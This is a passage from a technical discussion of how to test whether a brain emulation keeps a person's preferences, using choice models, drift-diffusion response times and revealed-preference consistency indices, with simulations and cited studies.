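Curvature and noise are harder to separate in risky choices. Olschewski and colleagues give an example with two questions. In the first, option A pays 18 with a 37% chance and 41 otherwise, and option B pays 8 with a 2% chance and 56 otherwise. In the second, option C pays 27 with a 76% chance and 47 otherwise, and option D pays 29 with a 12% chance and 45 otherwise. A cautious chooser with α = 0.8 and θ = 0.12 picks B 74% of the time and D 63% of the time. A risk-seeking chooser with α = 1.2 and θ = 0.0188 picks B and D at the same rates.

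With two probabilities and two unknowns, the model is identifiable in principle. But the predicted choice probabilities for the two choosers differ by less than one percentage point on each question, so an analyst would have to ask both questions tens of thousands of times to tell them apart. Olschewski and colleagues call this empirical underidentification. It arises here because B and D are so much better on average that both cautious and risk-seeking people prefer them. The answers mainly measure how often the chooser fails to pick the better option, which a change in either α or θ can explain.

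To see how common the problem is, they simulated the same two levels of α with 60 choices per simulated person. They set θ so that about 80% of choices followed the underlying preference, which is close to the consistency of real people in such experiments. They repeated each simulation 10,000 times and compared three sets of questions:

- The random set drew payoffs and probabilities at random.
- The no-dominance set, which several published studies had used, excluded dominated options and pairs with very unequal average payoffs.
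- The switching set included only pairs in which the preferred option changes somewhere between α = 0.2 and α = 2.8.

| Question set | Average error in α | Average error in θ | Upward bias in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 447% | over 400% |
| No dominance | 21% | 168% | over 100% |
| Switching | 12% | 76% | about 40% |

With the random set, roughly 35% of the fits classified a cautious chooser as risk-neutral or risk-seeking, or made the opposite mistake. The switching set did better because each of its questions has an indifference point within the plausible range of α. A popular ten-row list by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, repeated six times to make 60 choices, fell between the no-dominance and switching sets on a separate measure of how well each set distinguishes parameter values.

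The estimates of θ were too high in all three sets, so the simulated choosers looked more consistent than they were. With few choices, some choosers make almost no visible mistakes by luck, and their best-fitting θ can then be very large, whereas bad luck can lower it only to zero. If the person answered 60 questions and the emulation answered 600, this bias would be larger for the person, so the emulation could seem to have become noisier even if nothing had changed.

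The best correction for curvature depended on the questions. With the switching set, dividing by the variability of the options worked best. It reduced the average error in θ to 24% and left the error in α at 12%, whereas rescaling utilities across the whole set raised the error in α to 26%. With the random set, rescaling gave the best results overall. A recovery test on the planned questions is the practical way to choose between the two corrections.

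Estimating α accurately takes fewer choices than estimating θ. With 180 questions from the switching set, the average error in α fell to about 5%, while the error in θ was still about 40% without a correction and 14% with one. Reducing the error in θ to 10% took 300 choices, and reducing it to 5% took about 900. A change in preference is therefore easier to establish than a change in noise. These are best-case figures, because Olschewski and colleagues fitted each record with the model that had generated it, and a real person may follow some other rule.

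### Borrowing information from other people

A hierarchical model is one way to get more out of a short record. It fits many people at once and assumes that their parameters come from a common distribution, whose average and spread it also estimates. A person with few or erratic answers then gets an estimate closer to the group average, an effect known as shrinkage. In the simplest case, the estimate for one person is

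k × (own estimate) + (1 − k) × (group average), with k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the parameter between people, and s is the standard error of the person's own estimate. Long, consistent records have a small s, so they keep nearly all their weight. In a study of many people, this weighting usually helps because it limits the extreme values of θ that come from fitting each person separately and lowers the average error across the group.

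A hierarchical estimate can mislead when we want to know whether one individual has changed. Suppose w averages 0.5 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the original person's w was exactly 0.5. The emulation's own answers give w = 1/3 with a standard error of 0.1, which is about the precision that ten well-placed offers would yield. Then k is one half and the hierarchical estimate is 0.417, which shows only half of the change found in the emulation's own answers.

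Shrinkage can also make a difference in noise look like a change in preference. For example, an unusually generous person's own record might give w = 0.8 with a standard error of 0.04, and a hierarchical estimate of 0.76. If the emulation has the same w but answers less consistently, its own record might give 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1, and its hierarchical estimate would be 0.65. The emulation would seem less generous than the person, even though only its noise had increased.

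The makers could reduce both problems by giving the difference between person and emulation its own parameter, with a wide prior centred on zero. Other people's data can still help with quantities that are hard to estimate from a single record, such as the tremble rate. The makers should report the separate fits beside the hierarchical ones, so readers can see how much the group data influence the result.

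### Letting earlier answers choose later questions

Adaptive methods get more information from each question. They start with a range of plausible parameter values and pick the question expected to narrow that range most. After each answer, they recalculate how probable each value is and pick again. In the giving example, the first offer might be b = 8. If the person gives, higher values of w become more probable, and the next offer might be 6. Because people sometimes make mistakes, a good method lowers the probability of values that an answer contradicts but does not rule them out.

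An adaptive method's choice of questions depends on which parameter it is set up to measure. Offers near the indifference point are best for measuring w, but an answer exactly at that point, b = 8, gives no information about θ, because the person gives half the time there at any level of noise. If w is already known, the best offers for measuring θ are those where the person picks the better option about 92% of the time. With w = 0.5 and θ = 1, these are b = 3.2 and b = 12.8. An adaptive method that chooses questions only to measure preferences could therefore leave the baseline with little information about noise.

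Adaptive selection also complicates the comparison, because the questions that suit the person may not suit the emulation, especially if its preferences have shifted a long way. If each gets its own questions, any fault in the model may affect the two fits differently. A reasonable compromise is to give the emulation every question the person answered and then add an adaptive set of its own. If the emulation's answers to the two sets yield different parameters, the model is probably at fault. Olschewski and colleagues consider a fixed set like theirs a useful alternative when adaptive selection is impractical or the researcher does not want to make the assumptions it requires.

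### Two ways of asking about one preference

The preferences people express depend on the form of the question as well as its content. A researcher can ask somebody to choose between a gamble and $14, or ask what sure amount would be as good as the gamble. An answer below $14 to the second question implies a preference for the $14. Since the 1970s, experiments have tended to find that people choose the safer option more often than their stated values imply. Many psychologists concluded that people construct preferences on the spot rather than having stable ones.

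In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show that much of this disagreement could arise without any change in preference. Suppose the gamble's true value to someone is $12. When choosing, the person misjudges that value by a random amount with a standard deviation of $4, but when naming a value, the standard deviation is only $1. Offered a sure $14, the person will choose the money 69% of the time, but will state a value below $14 98% of the time. With a sure $10, the figures are 31% and 2%. The noisier method always gives percentages nearer to 50%, so the person looks bolder when the sure amount is $14 and more cautious when it is $10.

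If the errors are equally likely in either direction, the only remaining restriction on a single person with a stable preference is that both percentages must lie on the same side of 50%. This restriction need not hold for a group. For example, half the group might prefer the sure amount and choose it every time, but state values so erratically that only half of those values fall below the sure amount. The other half might prefer the gamble and always state values above the sure amount, but choose at random. Then 75% of all choices favour the sure amount and only 25% of the stated values do, although nobody's preference has changed. Under these weak assumptions, a gap of up to 50 percentage points is compatible with stable preferences.

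O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 more in which the same people had both made choices and stated values. In 70 to 80% of them, choices favoured the safer option more than values did. But under the strictest of their assumptions about noise and differences between people, only 20% of the first set of experiments and 12% of the second were statistically incompatible with stable preferences.

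But those tests were weak because they used only the overall percentages. When the researchers linked each person's choices to their stated values, and assumed that preferences and errors were normally distributed, they rejected the hypothesis that preferences were stable in about 80% of 84 data sets. Choices showed more risk aversion than stated values in about half the data sets, and less in the rest. The rejections could mean that the form of the question affects what people want, or that the assumption of normal distributions was wrong.

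Either reading is a reason to ask the person and the emulation questions in the same format. If the person chose between pairs of options but the emulation names the smallest gain for which it would give, a difference between them may come from the format. Fitting a separate noise level to each format would remove only part of the problem.

### Building the question set

The baseline question set should have offers on both sides of the person's indifference point, some close to it and some far enough away that the person picks the better option about nine times in ten. The makers won't know the indifference point at the start, but they could estimate it roughly with a short adaptive round. They should also allow for an emulation whose indifference point has moved. In the giving example, halving w would move the indifference point from 8 to 16, so the set needs a few offers well above 12,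 even though the person would nearly always accept them.

Price lists should come in pairs, one with an early switch and one with a late switch. Balancing them perfectly is impossible when nobody knows the emulation's preferences in advance. Andersson and colleagues therefore recommend modelling differences in noise as well as balancing the lists.

In simulations by Olschewski and colleagues, 60 different questions recovered the parameters at least as well as 15 questions asked four times each, with a greater advantage for θ than for α. Repeated questions are still useful for checking consistency without relying on the model. In earlier experiments, people who faced the same pair of gambles twice made the same choice 75 to 85% of the time. Repeating about a dozen questions, far enough apart that the person is unlikely to remember the first answer, would give a rough figure of this kind for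 both the person and the emulation.

Dominated options do not help measure w, but they directly test for slips if the stakes are large enough. Giving up 4 units so that a stranger gains nothing is better evidence of a slip than giving up 1, which softmax noise alone can explain. A few such questions cannot measure the slip rate precisely. Even with 20, a person who slips 10% of the time has a 12% chance of making no slips.

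The last step before collecting the baseline is to test whether the design can recover a change in the parameters. A design can estimate each parameter fairly well and still miss a difference between two fits, because the difference contains the errors of both. The analyst simulates choices by a person and an altered emulation, fits the model to both records, and counts how often the fits show the right change. The analyst should also alter only the noise and count how often the fits show a changed preference, then alter only the preferences and count how often the fits show changed noise.

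The table shows the chance that a conventional test at the 5% level would detect each change under the first plan in the giving example. These are preliminary estimates from the large-sample formula.

| Change in the emulation | 60 answers each | 60 from the person, unlimited from the emulation | 240 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| w falls from 0.5 to 1/3 | 85% | 99% | over 99% |
| w falls from 0.5 to 0.417 | 37% | 57% | 90% |
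| θ falls from 1 to 0.5 | 30% | 45% | 83% |

Sixty answers each from the person and the emulation would usually reveal a large loss of generosity but would miss a halving of θ more than two times in three. An emulation might answer thousands of questions, but that would not make up for a short baseline, which nobody can lengthen afterwards if the scan destroys the brain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the halved θ, the makers would need about 225 answers from each, or about 140 from the person if the emulation can answer any number of questions. Full simulations would probably give higher numbers, since the formula ignores the upward bias in θ.

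## Using response times to locate the change

A halving of θ is hard to detect from a short record of choices, but response times help show what went wrong. Softmax can give the same low θ to a careless chooser, who makes mistakes quickly, and a confused one, who makes them slowly.

### The parts of the drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, treats a decision as a running tally of evidence. In the giving example, the tally starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for giving and one for keeping. It moves in small random steps, with a tendency towards the option the person prefers, and the person chooses the option whose boundary it reaches first. Over a short time dt, the tally X changes by

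dX = v dt + s dW

where dW is a random step with an average of zero and a variance of dt.

The drift rate v is the tally's average rate of change. A strong preference for giving makes v large and positive, and a preference for keeping makes it negative. At the indifference point v is zero, so only random steps move the tally to a boundary. The within-trial noise s sets the size of those steps.

The boundary separation a is the distance between the two boundaries. It measures caution, since a person with a larger a gathers more evidence before choosing. The starting point allows for bias. If the tally starts closer to the boundary for keeping, the person leans towards keeping before seeing the offer. Non-decision time covers everything outside the comparison, such as reading the offer and pressing a button. It lengthens every response but doesn't affect which option the person picks.

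When the tally starts halfway between the boundaries, two formulas describe the outcome:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/2v) · tanh(av/2s²)

v is the drift towards the better option, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows from 0. As v approaches zero, the mean decision time approaches a²/(4s²). The response time is the decision time plus the non-decision time.

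### What θ combines

Suppose the drift is proportional to the difference in utility, so that v = m(wb − c). The drift sensitivity m is the amount of drift that one unit of utility produces. The first formula then becomes

P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(am/s²)(wb − c)))

This is the softmax rule with θ = am/s². θ therefore combines drift sensitivity, caution and noise, so a change in any of them could make it fall. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) makes the same point about models of learning, in which the softmax sensitivity to reward is proportional to caution.

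The baseline person has θ = 1, which could come from a = 2, m = 0.5 and s = 1. At b = 12, giving is better by two units of utility, so v = 1. The person gives 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average to decide. Halving the drift lowers the rate of giving to 73% and raises the decision time to 0.92 seconds. Halving the boundary separation also lowers the rate to 73%, but it reduces the decision time to 0.23 seconds, a quarter of the time with halved drift.

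The table adds an emulation with twice the noise variance s² and the slightly less generous emulation from the original example. Times are mean decision times in seconds.

| Chooser | θ | P(give) at b = 12 | Time at b = 4 | Time at b = 8 | Time at b = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline person | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Half the drift sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
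| Half the boundary separation | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Twice the noise variance | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Slightly less generous (w = 0.417) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

At b = 12, the less sensitive emulation and the less generous one have the same drift, so their choices and response times don't differ, and the makers still need a range of offers to tell them apart. Decisions are slowest at the indifference point, which stays at b = 8 for the less sensitive emulation and moves to 9.6 for the less generous one. Response times therefore give an estimate of the indifference point in addition to the one from choices.

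*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) gives a result that makes the separation easy to calculate. If each choice to give scores +1 and each choice to keep scores −1, the average score divided by the mean decision time equals 2v/a, the drift divided by the distance from the starting point to either boundary. With s = 1, the log odds of giving equal av. For an emulation that gives 73% of the time with a mean decision time of 0.92 seconds, the ratio is 0.46/0.92 = 0.5 and the log odds are 1, so v is 0.5 and a is 2. If the mean decision time is 0.23 seconds instead, the ratio is 2, and v and a are both 1.

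Real response times include non-decision time, so their average alone is not enough to locate the change. A longer non-decision time adds the same amount to every response time, whereas a change in drift or caution also changes how widely the times vary. Fitting methods use this difference to separate non-decision time from drift and caution.

Response times are much better for detecting a loss of caution than a loss of drift. Suppose the person and the emulation each answer 60 offers like b = 12, and the makers know the non-decision time. Halving the boundary separation would shorten the average decision by 0.53 seconds, with a standard error of about 0.08, so the makers would almost certainly detect it. Halving the drift would lengthen the average decision by 0.16 seconds, with a standard error of 0.12, and a conventional test on the average times would detect it only about a quarter of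 the time.

### When a bias looks like a preference

A shifted starting point can look like a changed preference. Suppose an emulation has the person's w, but its tally starts only 34% of the way from the boundary for keeping to the boundary for giving. It gives 5%, 34% and 76% of the time at b = 4, 8 and 12, compared with 9%, 34% and 73% for the less generous emulation. A few hundred choices would barely distinguish the two.

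The two emulations differ in their response times. With a central starting point, decisions to give and decisions to keep take equally long on average at any one offer. At b = 8, the emulation with the shifted starting point takes 0.75 seconds to keep and 1.18 seconds to give, because the tally has further to travel to reach a decision to give. The less generous emulation takes 0.96 seconds for either.

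### What the times cannot settle

Multiplying a, v and s by the same number leaves every choice probability and every decision time unchanged. The data therefore determine these three parameters only up to a common scale, so analysts have to fix one. *CogFormer* (2026) describes setting s to 1 as a standard constraint.

This convention matters if the emulation's fault is extra noise in the tally. If the emulation has twice the noise variance and the analyst still sets s = 1, its fitted drift and boundary separation will both fall by 29%. An emulation that really had become both less cautious and less sensitive would produce the same fit.

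Response times also cannot distinguish weaker wanting from poorer processing as the cause of a lower drift, because caring half as much about every outcome has exactly the same effect as halving m. The makers can now rule out lost caution as the explanation, but they still cannot tell whether the emulation is apathetic or processing information less well.

A task that involves no preference, such as judging which of two numbers is larger, might help. If the emulation's drift falls on this task too, poor processing becomes the more likely explanation. If it falls only in choices about money, weaker wanting becomes more likely. The result would not be conclusive, because an apathetic emulation might put less effort into everything.

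### How often specialists find the right cause

All these calculations assume a chooser who follows the model exactly. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) reports a blind test of how well the method works on real people. Twenty psychology students judged whether clouds of moving dots were going left or right. On easy trials, 20% of the dots moved together, and on hard trials only 10% did. In some blocks the students got a warning if they took more than 0.8 seconds, and in others they got a message when they made an error. In some blocks one direction was twice as common as the other, which encouraged a bias.

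The raw results resemble the worked example. Under time pressure, making the dots harder to read lowered accuracy from 85% to 75% and lengthened responses by 0.03 seconds. With hard dots, adding time pressure lowered accuracy from 86% to 75% and shortened responses by 0.23 seconds.

Dutilh and colleagues made 14 data sets from the responses, each comparing two conditions, and sent them to 17 teams of specialists without revealing what differed. For each data set, the teams had to decide whether ease of processing, caution, bias and non-decision time had risen, fallen or stayed the same. No two teams used the same procedure. Answering "no difference" to everything would have scored 52%, and the teams averaged 71%, with scores between 62% and 84%.

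Many of the errors occurred when the researchers had changed caution. In those cases, teams that used diffusion models tended to report a change in non-decision time too. If judgments about non-decision time are left out, seven of the ten diffusion analyses scored above 80%, and the best scored 93%. Dutilh and colleagues warn that they chose this comparison after seeing the results. Teams that used a rival model, the linear ballistic accumulator, tended to report a change in ease of processing instead. In that model, evidence for each option builds up separately and without moment-to-moment noise.

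Some of these answers may have been right. People who are trying to be accurate may concentrate harder, or check the button before pressing it, so the instructions may have changed more than caution. If a fit to an emulation's data shows both lower caution and a shorter non-decision time, a single fault may have caused both.

Complicated methods did no better than simple ones. The team with the highest score used formulas whose only inputs are accuracy and the mean and variance of the response times.

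### How much data the fits need

*Divide-and-Conquer* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested parameter recovery on choosers simulated from the model itself. Each chooser faced four conditions with different drifts but the same boundary separation, starting point and non-decision time. With 100 trials per condition, a standard Bayesian fit missed the true drift by about 0.19 on average, when typical drifts were around 1.8. With 500 trials, the error fell to 0.08. Boundary separation was easier to recover, with an average error of 0.06 at 100 trials, when its typical value was around 1.4.

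Even the smallest of these records contains 400 responses, four times as many as a baseline of a hundred choices. Wu and colleagues also trained a neural network that estimated the parameters of 100 simulated choosers in about 0.2 seconds, compared with 12.5 minutes for the standard fit. At that speed, the makers could run recovery tests on many designs before the person answers any questions.

Parameter recovery can be worse in more complex tasks. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) fitted a model to a learning task in which one choice leads to a second. The drift parameters recovered moderately or poorly, but still better than the inverse temperatures in a version of the model that used choices alone.

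Choices about money pose another problem because the analyst has to estimate the person's utilities and the drift together. In *The drift diffusion model as the choice rule* (2020), Peters and D'Esposito did this for 19 healthy people and nine with frontal brain damage. Each made 224 choices between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, and 112 choices between a sure $10 and a gamble. The discount rates agreed well with those from softmax. When the researchers refitted the model to ten simulated data sets, they generally recovered individual people's parameters well. But the fits pooled information across the group, so estimates from one person's data alone would have been less precise.

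The data did not support the assumption that drift is proportional to the difference in value. For many participants, the proportional model predicted responses that were too slow for moderate differences and too fast for large ones. A model in which drift levels off at a maximum fitted both tasks better. For the healthy participants' choices about delayed payments, the proportional model predicted a median of 75% of choices correctly, while the levelling-off model and softmax both predicted 91%. The formula θ = am/s² is therefore only an approximation and should work best when the differences in utility are small.

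Drift may also depend on more than the overall value of each option. Lee, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *Risky decisions are influenced by individual attributes*, asked 40 men to make 240 choices between gambles such as a 90% chance of €20 and a 30% chance of €60. Both are worth €18 on average, but the 90 stands out as the largest number on the screen. Whether a probability or an amount stood out affected both choices and response times, separately from the difference in average value. The best model for the whole group included parallel comparisons of probabilities, amounts and average values. An emulation that gave more attention to one of these could presumably show a changed drift on only some questions, even if it valued money exactly as the person did.

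### Finding a preference without choosing a noise model

A diffusion model replaces one set of assumptions about noise with another. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can sometimes reveal a preference without any assumption about the shape of the noise. It defines the preferred option as the one with the higher average utility, although utility may vary from moment to moment.

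Choices alone cannot reveal a preference in this sense. Their example is a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 20 with a 5% chance and nothing otherwise. Utility is x^α, and α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one choice to the next. The person takes the sure payment whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. Yet the gamble has slightly higher utility on average, because when the person does prefer it, the preference can be very strong. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the sure payment.

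The remedy relies on the finding that people decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Let p be the probability of choosing x rather than y, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices that take no longer than t. The person prefers x, whatever the shape of the noise, if

p · F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_y(t) for every t

In other words, whatever time limit the analyst applies, the person must have chosen x at least as often as y within it. The preference is strict if the person chose x more often than y within at least one of those limits.

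Suppose someone faces the same offer 100 times and gives on 60 of them. If 20 of the choices made within a second are to give and 10 are to keep, and giving stays ahead at every other time limit, the person prefers giving. If the counts within a second are 10 to give and 25 to keep, the condition fails. The quick decisions to keep may come from moments when the person strongly wanted to keep the money, and these could outweigh a larger number of weak preferences for giving. (With so few choices, sampling error would matter as well.)

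In the gamble example, the condition fails for both options. The sure payment is chosen more often overall, but the gamble is chosen in all of the fastest fifth of decisions. The analyst therefore draws no conclusion.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the condition always identifies the right preference when the data come from a diffusion model with a central starting point. The same is true of softmax and other models with symmetric noise, provided that larger utility differences produce faster decisions. An analyst who accepts one of these models can therefore use the condition to find out which option a person prefers, but not how strong the preference is or how noisy the choices are.

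The condition could show that an emulation's preference has reversed. If the person's record meets the condition for giving at b = 10 and the emulation's record meets it for keeping, a change in noise alone cannot explain the difference. But the test needs many answers to the same offer, and a bias in the starting point can make it unreliable. The emulation that started closer to keeping would choose to keep in most of its fastest decisions, even at b = 12, where it prefers to give.

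With stronger assumptions, times can also predict choices that nobody recorded. Suppose the person chose charity A over charity C 88% of the time and charity B over charity C 73% of the time, but never had to choose between A and B. If the noise is symmetric and has the same shape for every pair, the calculation has two steps:

- Find the time by which the person had made 1/(2 × 0.73), or 68%, of the choices of B over C.
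- Multiply 0.88 by the share of choices of A over C that the person had made by that time. If the share is 83%, the predicted chance of choosing A over B is 0.73.

The makers could use such predictions to check an emulation on questions not in the baseline, but only if the person had answered the recorded questions many times.

### Measuring time in an emulation

Timing an emulation raises special problems, though these are inferred. The most obvious is that an emulation may not run at the speed of a brain. Schons reports a rate of a 120th of real speed for a basic human-scale model. At that rate, a 0.76-second decision would take 91 seconds of real time. The makers should measure the decision time in simulated time, by multiplying the number of time steps by the length of each step.

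If wall-clock timing multiplies every response time by 120 and the choices stay the same, the fitted drift falls by a factor of about 11 and the boundary separation rises by the same factor, so their product and θ don't change. The emulation would appear extremely cautious and almost insensitive to the options, when it was only running slowly. If the computer's speed also varied during the test, the response times would be more spread out, which would distort the fit further.

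The test also has to run in simulated time. An offer shown on a screen for three seconds of real time would be visible to this emulation for only 0.025 simulated seconds.

A milder version of the same pattern could appear even when the makers measure time correctly. If all the simulated neurons respond 20% too slowly, every decision will take 20% longer in simulated time. The fitted drift will fall by about 9% and the boundary separation will rise by about 10%, again with no change in the choices. Non-decision time should also rise by 20% if the slowing affects the whole brain. This result would suggest an error in the cells' timing rather than a changed preference.

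A new body or interface could change non-decision time on its own. The emulation may receive the offer as a signal to a simulated eye and answer through a simulated hand, or the makers may bypass both. Suppose the new arrangement adds 0.3 seconds to every response, but the analyst keeps non-decision time at the person's value. The average decision at b = 12 will then appear to take 1.06 seconds instead of 0.76, and the fit will show 15% less drift and 18% more caution. The analyst should therefore estimate non-decision time separately for the person and the emulation.

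A simple task, such as pressing a button when a light appears, would roughly measure the delay from the interface but not the time needed to read an offer, which can be substantial. In the study by Peters and D'Esposito, non-decision time averaged almost a second for the healthy participants.

All of this requires a baseline that includes response times. The makers would have to record them before the scan, along with the screen layout, the device the person used to answer and any instructions about speed, so that the emulation can take the test under the same conditions.

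## Testing consistency without assuming a utility function

Every fit so far has assumed a formula for utility, such as wb − c. If the person follows some other rule, the estimates of both w and θ can be wrong. Revealed preference tests don't need a formula, because they check only whether some utility function could have produced the choices. They do require questions in which the person divides a budget between two goods, at prices that change from one question to the next, rather than accepting or refusing an offer.

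### When two purchases contradict each other

Suppose the two goods are money for oneself and money for a stranger, and the budget is always 10 tokens. In the first question, a unit for oneself costs 1 token and a unit for the stranger costs 2. The person buys 2 units for themselves and 4 for the stranger, written (2, 4). In the second question, the prices are reversed, and the person buys (4, 2). Both purchases use up the budget.

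At the first prices, (4, 2) would have cost 4 + 4 = 8 tokens. The person could afford it but bought (2, 4), so (2, 4) is *directly revealed preferred* to (4, 2). At the second prices, (2, 4) would have cost 8 tokens, but the person bought (4, 2). Each time, the rejected bundle would have left 2 tokens to spend on more of both goods. The first purchase therefore implies that (2, 4) is strictly better than (4, 2), and the second implies that it is strictly worse.

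A chain of choices can also reveal a preference. If somebody chooses A when they could afford B, and on another occasion chooses B when they could afford C, then A is *indirectly revealed preferred* to C, even if they never had a choice between A and C. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if A is revealed preferred to C, directly or through a chain, the person must never choose C when A would have cost strictly less. The axiom allows them to choose C when A would have cost the same, since they may be indifferent.

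In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that always rises with more goods could have produced it. His theorem turns the search for such a function into a list of inequalities. Each chosen bundle i gets a utility number U_i and a positive number λ_i, the value of one extra token in that question. For every pair of choices i and j, the numbers must satisfy

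U_j ≤ U_i + λ_i × (cost of bundle j at prices i − amount spent in question i)

In the example, this gives U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. Linear programming can check a long record in the same way. The survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) points out that, by the theorem, if any increasing utility function fits the choices, one with diminishing returns fits them too, so the analyst does not have to decide how the function curves.

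### Measuring the size of a contradiction

A GARP test shows only whether a record of choices satisfies the axiom, and records covering many budgets nearly always fail. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, found that a negligible number of people in three experiments satisfied GARP exactly. Economists therefore measure how far a record falls short.

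The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. The analyst multiplies every budget by a number e, no greater than 1, so that a choice reveals a preference only over bundles that would have cost less than e times the amount spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which no contradictions remain. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of 10 tokens, so the contradiction disappears when e falls to 0.8, which is the CCEI. One interpretation is that the person wasted up to 20% of the budget.

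Other measures count different things:

- Varian's index shrinks each budget separately and looks for the smallest set of cuts that works. In the example, it is enough to cut one budget by a fifth. (An extension of this idea can also measure how badly a particular utility formula fits.)
- The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another.
- The money-pump index is the share of spending that a trader could extract. The trader buys (2, 4) at the second prices for 8 tokens and sells it to the person at the first prices for 10, then does the same with (4, 2) the other way round. The profit is 4 tokens out of 20.

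The table shows how they differ. In the middle column, the person makes 18 more choices that contradict no others. In the last column, the 20 choices form ten separate contradictory pairs, but each rejected bundle would have saved only 1% of the budget.

| Measure | The two choices alone | The same two among 20 | Ten tiny clashes among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Varian's index (average over budgets) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
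| Houtman–Maks | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Money pump (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The CCEI depends on the worst contradiction, however rare it is. The Houtman–Maks index does not account for the size of a contradiction, so a trivial imprecision counts as much as a serious blunder.

The choice of index matters less when researchers only want to rank people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, scored 1,055 Chinese supermarket customers on four indices and found rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.99. For a single emulation, disagreements between indices could help distinguish kinds of error. A brief failure in the simulation might spoil one choice out of twenty, which would lower the CCEI but barely change Houtman–Maks. A slight imprecision in every choice would change Houtman–Maks but barely lower the CCEI. This is an inference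 from how the indices work, and nobody has tried it.

### Why weak budgets give high scores

A high score means little if the chooser could not have failed the test. Choices can violate GARP only if budget lines cross. If the size of the budget changes but prices don't, the lines never cross, and even random choices will score 1.

*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the standard check back to Gary Becker's 1962 discussion of consumers who choose at random along their budget lines. In 1987 Stephen Bronars used such consumers to measure the power of a set of budgets, which is the share of random choosers who violate GARP on it.

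The two questions in the example have a power of only one in nine. A random chooser contradicts themselves only if they buy at most 3⅓ of a possible 10 units for themselves in the first question and at least 3⅓ of a possible 5 in the second, and each of these happens a third of the time. Power rises quickly with more questions. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) used budgets much like these and calculated a power of 92% with 20 questions and over 99.9% with 40.

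Beating random choosers may still not be enough, as Chen and colleagues' data show. Their customers divided tokens between two accounts in an experiment with 22 budgets, and supermarket records showed how the same customers split their spending between meat and vegetables over 24 months. The average CCEI was almost the same in both settings, at 0.941 and 0.946, and random choices scored far lower. Only 1.5% of random choosers scored above 0.9 on the experiment's budgets, and at the supermarket random choices averaged above 0.9 on only 6.2% of the customers' sets of budgets. The researchers then shuffled each person's spending shares across that person's budgets 10,000 times and counted somebody as an approximate utility maximizer if fewer than 5% of the shuffled records scored higher than the real one. In the experiment 77% of the customers passed, compared with 23% at the supermarket. Shuffling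 keeps a person's usual spending shares but breaks their link to each month's prices. Somebody who splits their spending in much the same way every month will score well in any order, so a high score at the supermarket may partly reflect a steady habit.

The makers of an emulation should therefore report the scores of random choosers and shuffled records alongside the real record's score. They should also ask the person and the emulation the same questions, because otherwise a difference in the test's power to detect inconsistency could look like a difference in consistency.

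### How people score

*Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (Choi, Fisman and colleagues, 2007) introduced the task that many later studies use. The participant clicks a point on a line showing every affordable split of tokens between two accounts, and the computer later picks one of the accounts at random to pay out. The 93 participants, students and staff at Berkeley, each answered 50 such questions, and their average CCEI was 0.937.

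Choi, Kariv and colleagues put 25 of these questions to 1,182 Dutch adults in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013; journal article 2014). The average score was lower, at 0.881, and scores varied widely. Slides by co-author Silverman (2015) give a median of 0.930, but a tenth of the participants scored below about 0.68. Almost 60% of the Dutch sample passed the common but arbitrary threshold of 0.9, compared with over 80% in the mainly student samples that Polisson and colleagues examined.

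In the Dutch study, people with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, and younger people were more consistent than older ones. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes, education and families. The researchers concluded that the score measures a general ability to make good decisions.

Chen and colleagues' results make that hard to accept in full. Consistency in their experiment was not correlated with consistency at the supermarket. In a second experiment, with 302 customers, the correlation in consistency was 0.41 between choices about risk and choices about sharing money, and 0.25 between choices about sharing and choices about food. If the makers want to know whether an emulation still gives money away consistently, they should test it on giving, since a good score on gambles would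 be weak evidence of that.

Choices can also be inconsistent for several reasons. Choi, Kariv and colleagues list slips, rules of thumb that fail on some budgets, and unobserved influences that change what the person wants from one question to the next. We can't tell from a low CCEI alone which of these is responsible, whether the chooser is an emulation or a person who is drunk, distracted or brain-injured.

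### How far to trust one person's score

Nitsch and colleagues examined whether people get the same score when tested twice. In their task, people shared money with their best friend at varying exchange rates. In the larger of two initial studies, 148 people answered 40 questions in each of three formats, then answered them all again. The researchers also reanalysed five published data sets, including both from Choi's teams, for a total of over 1,600 participants.

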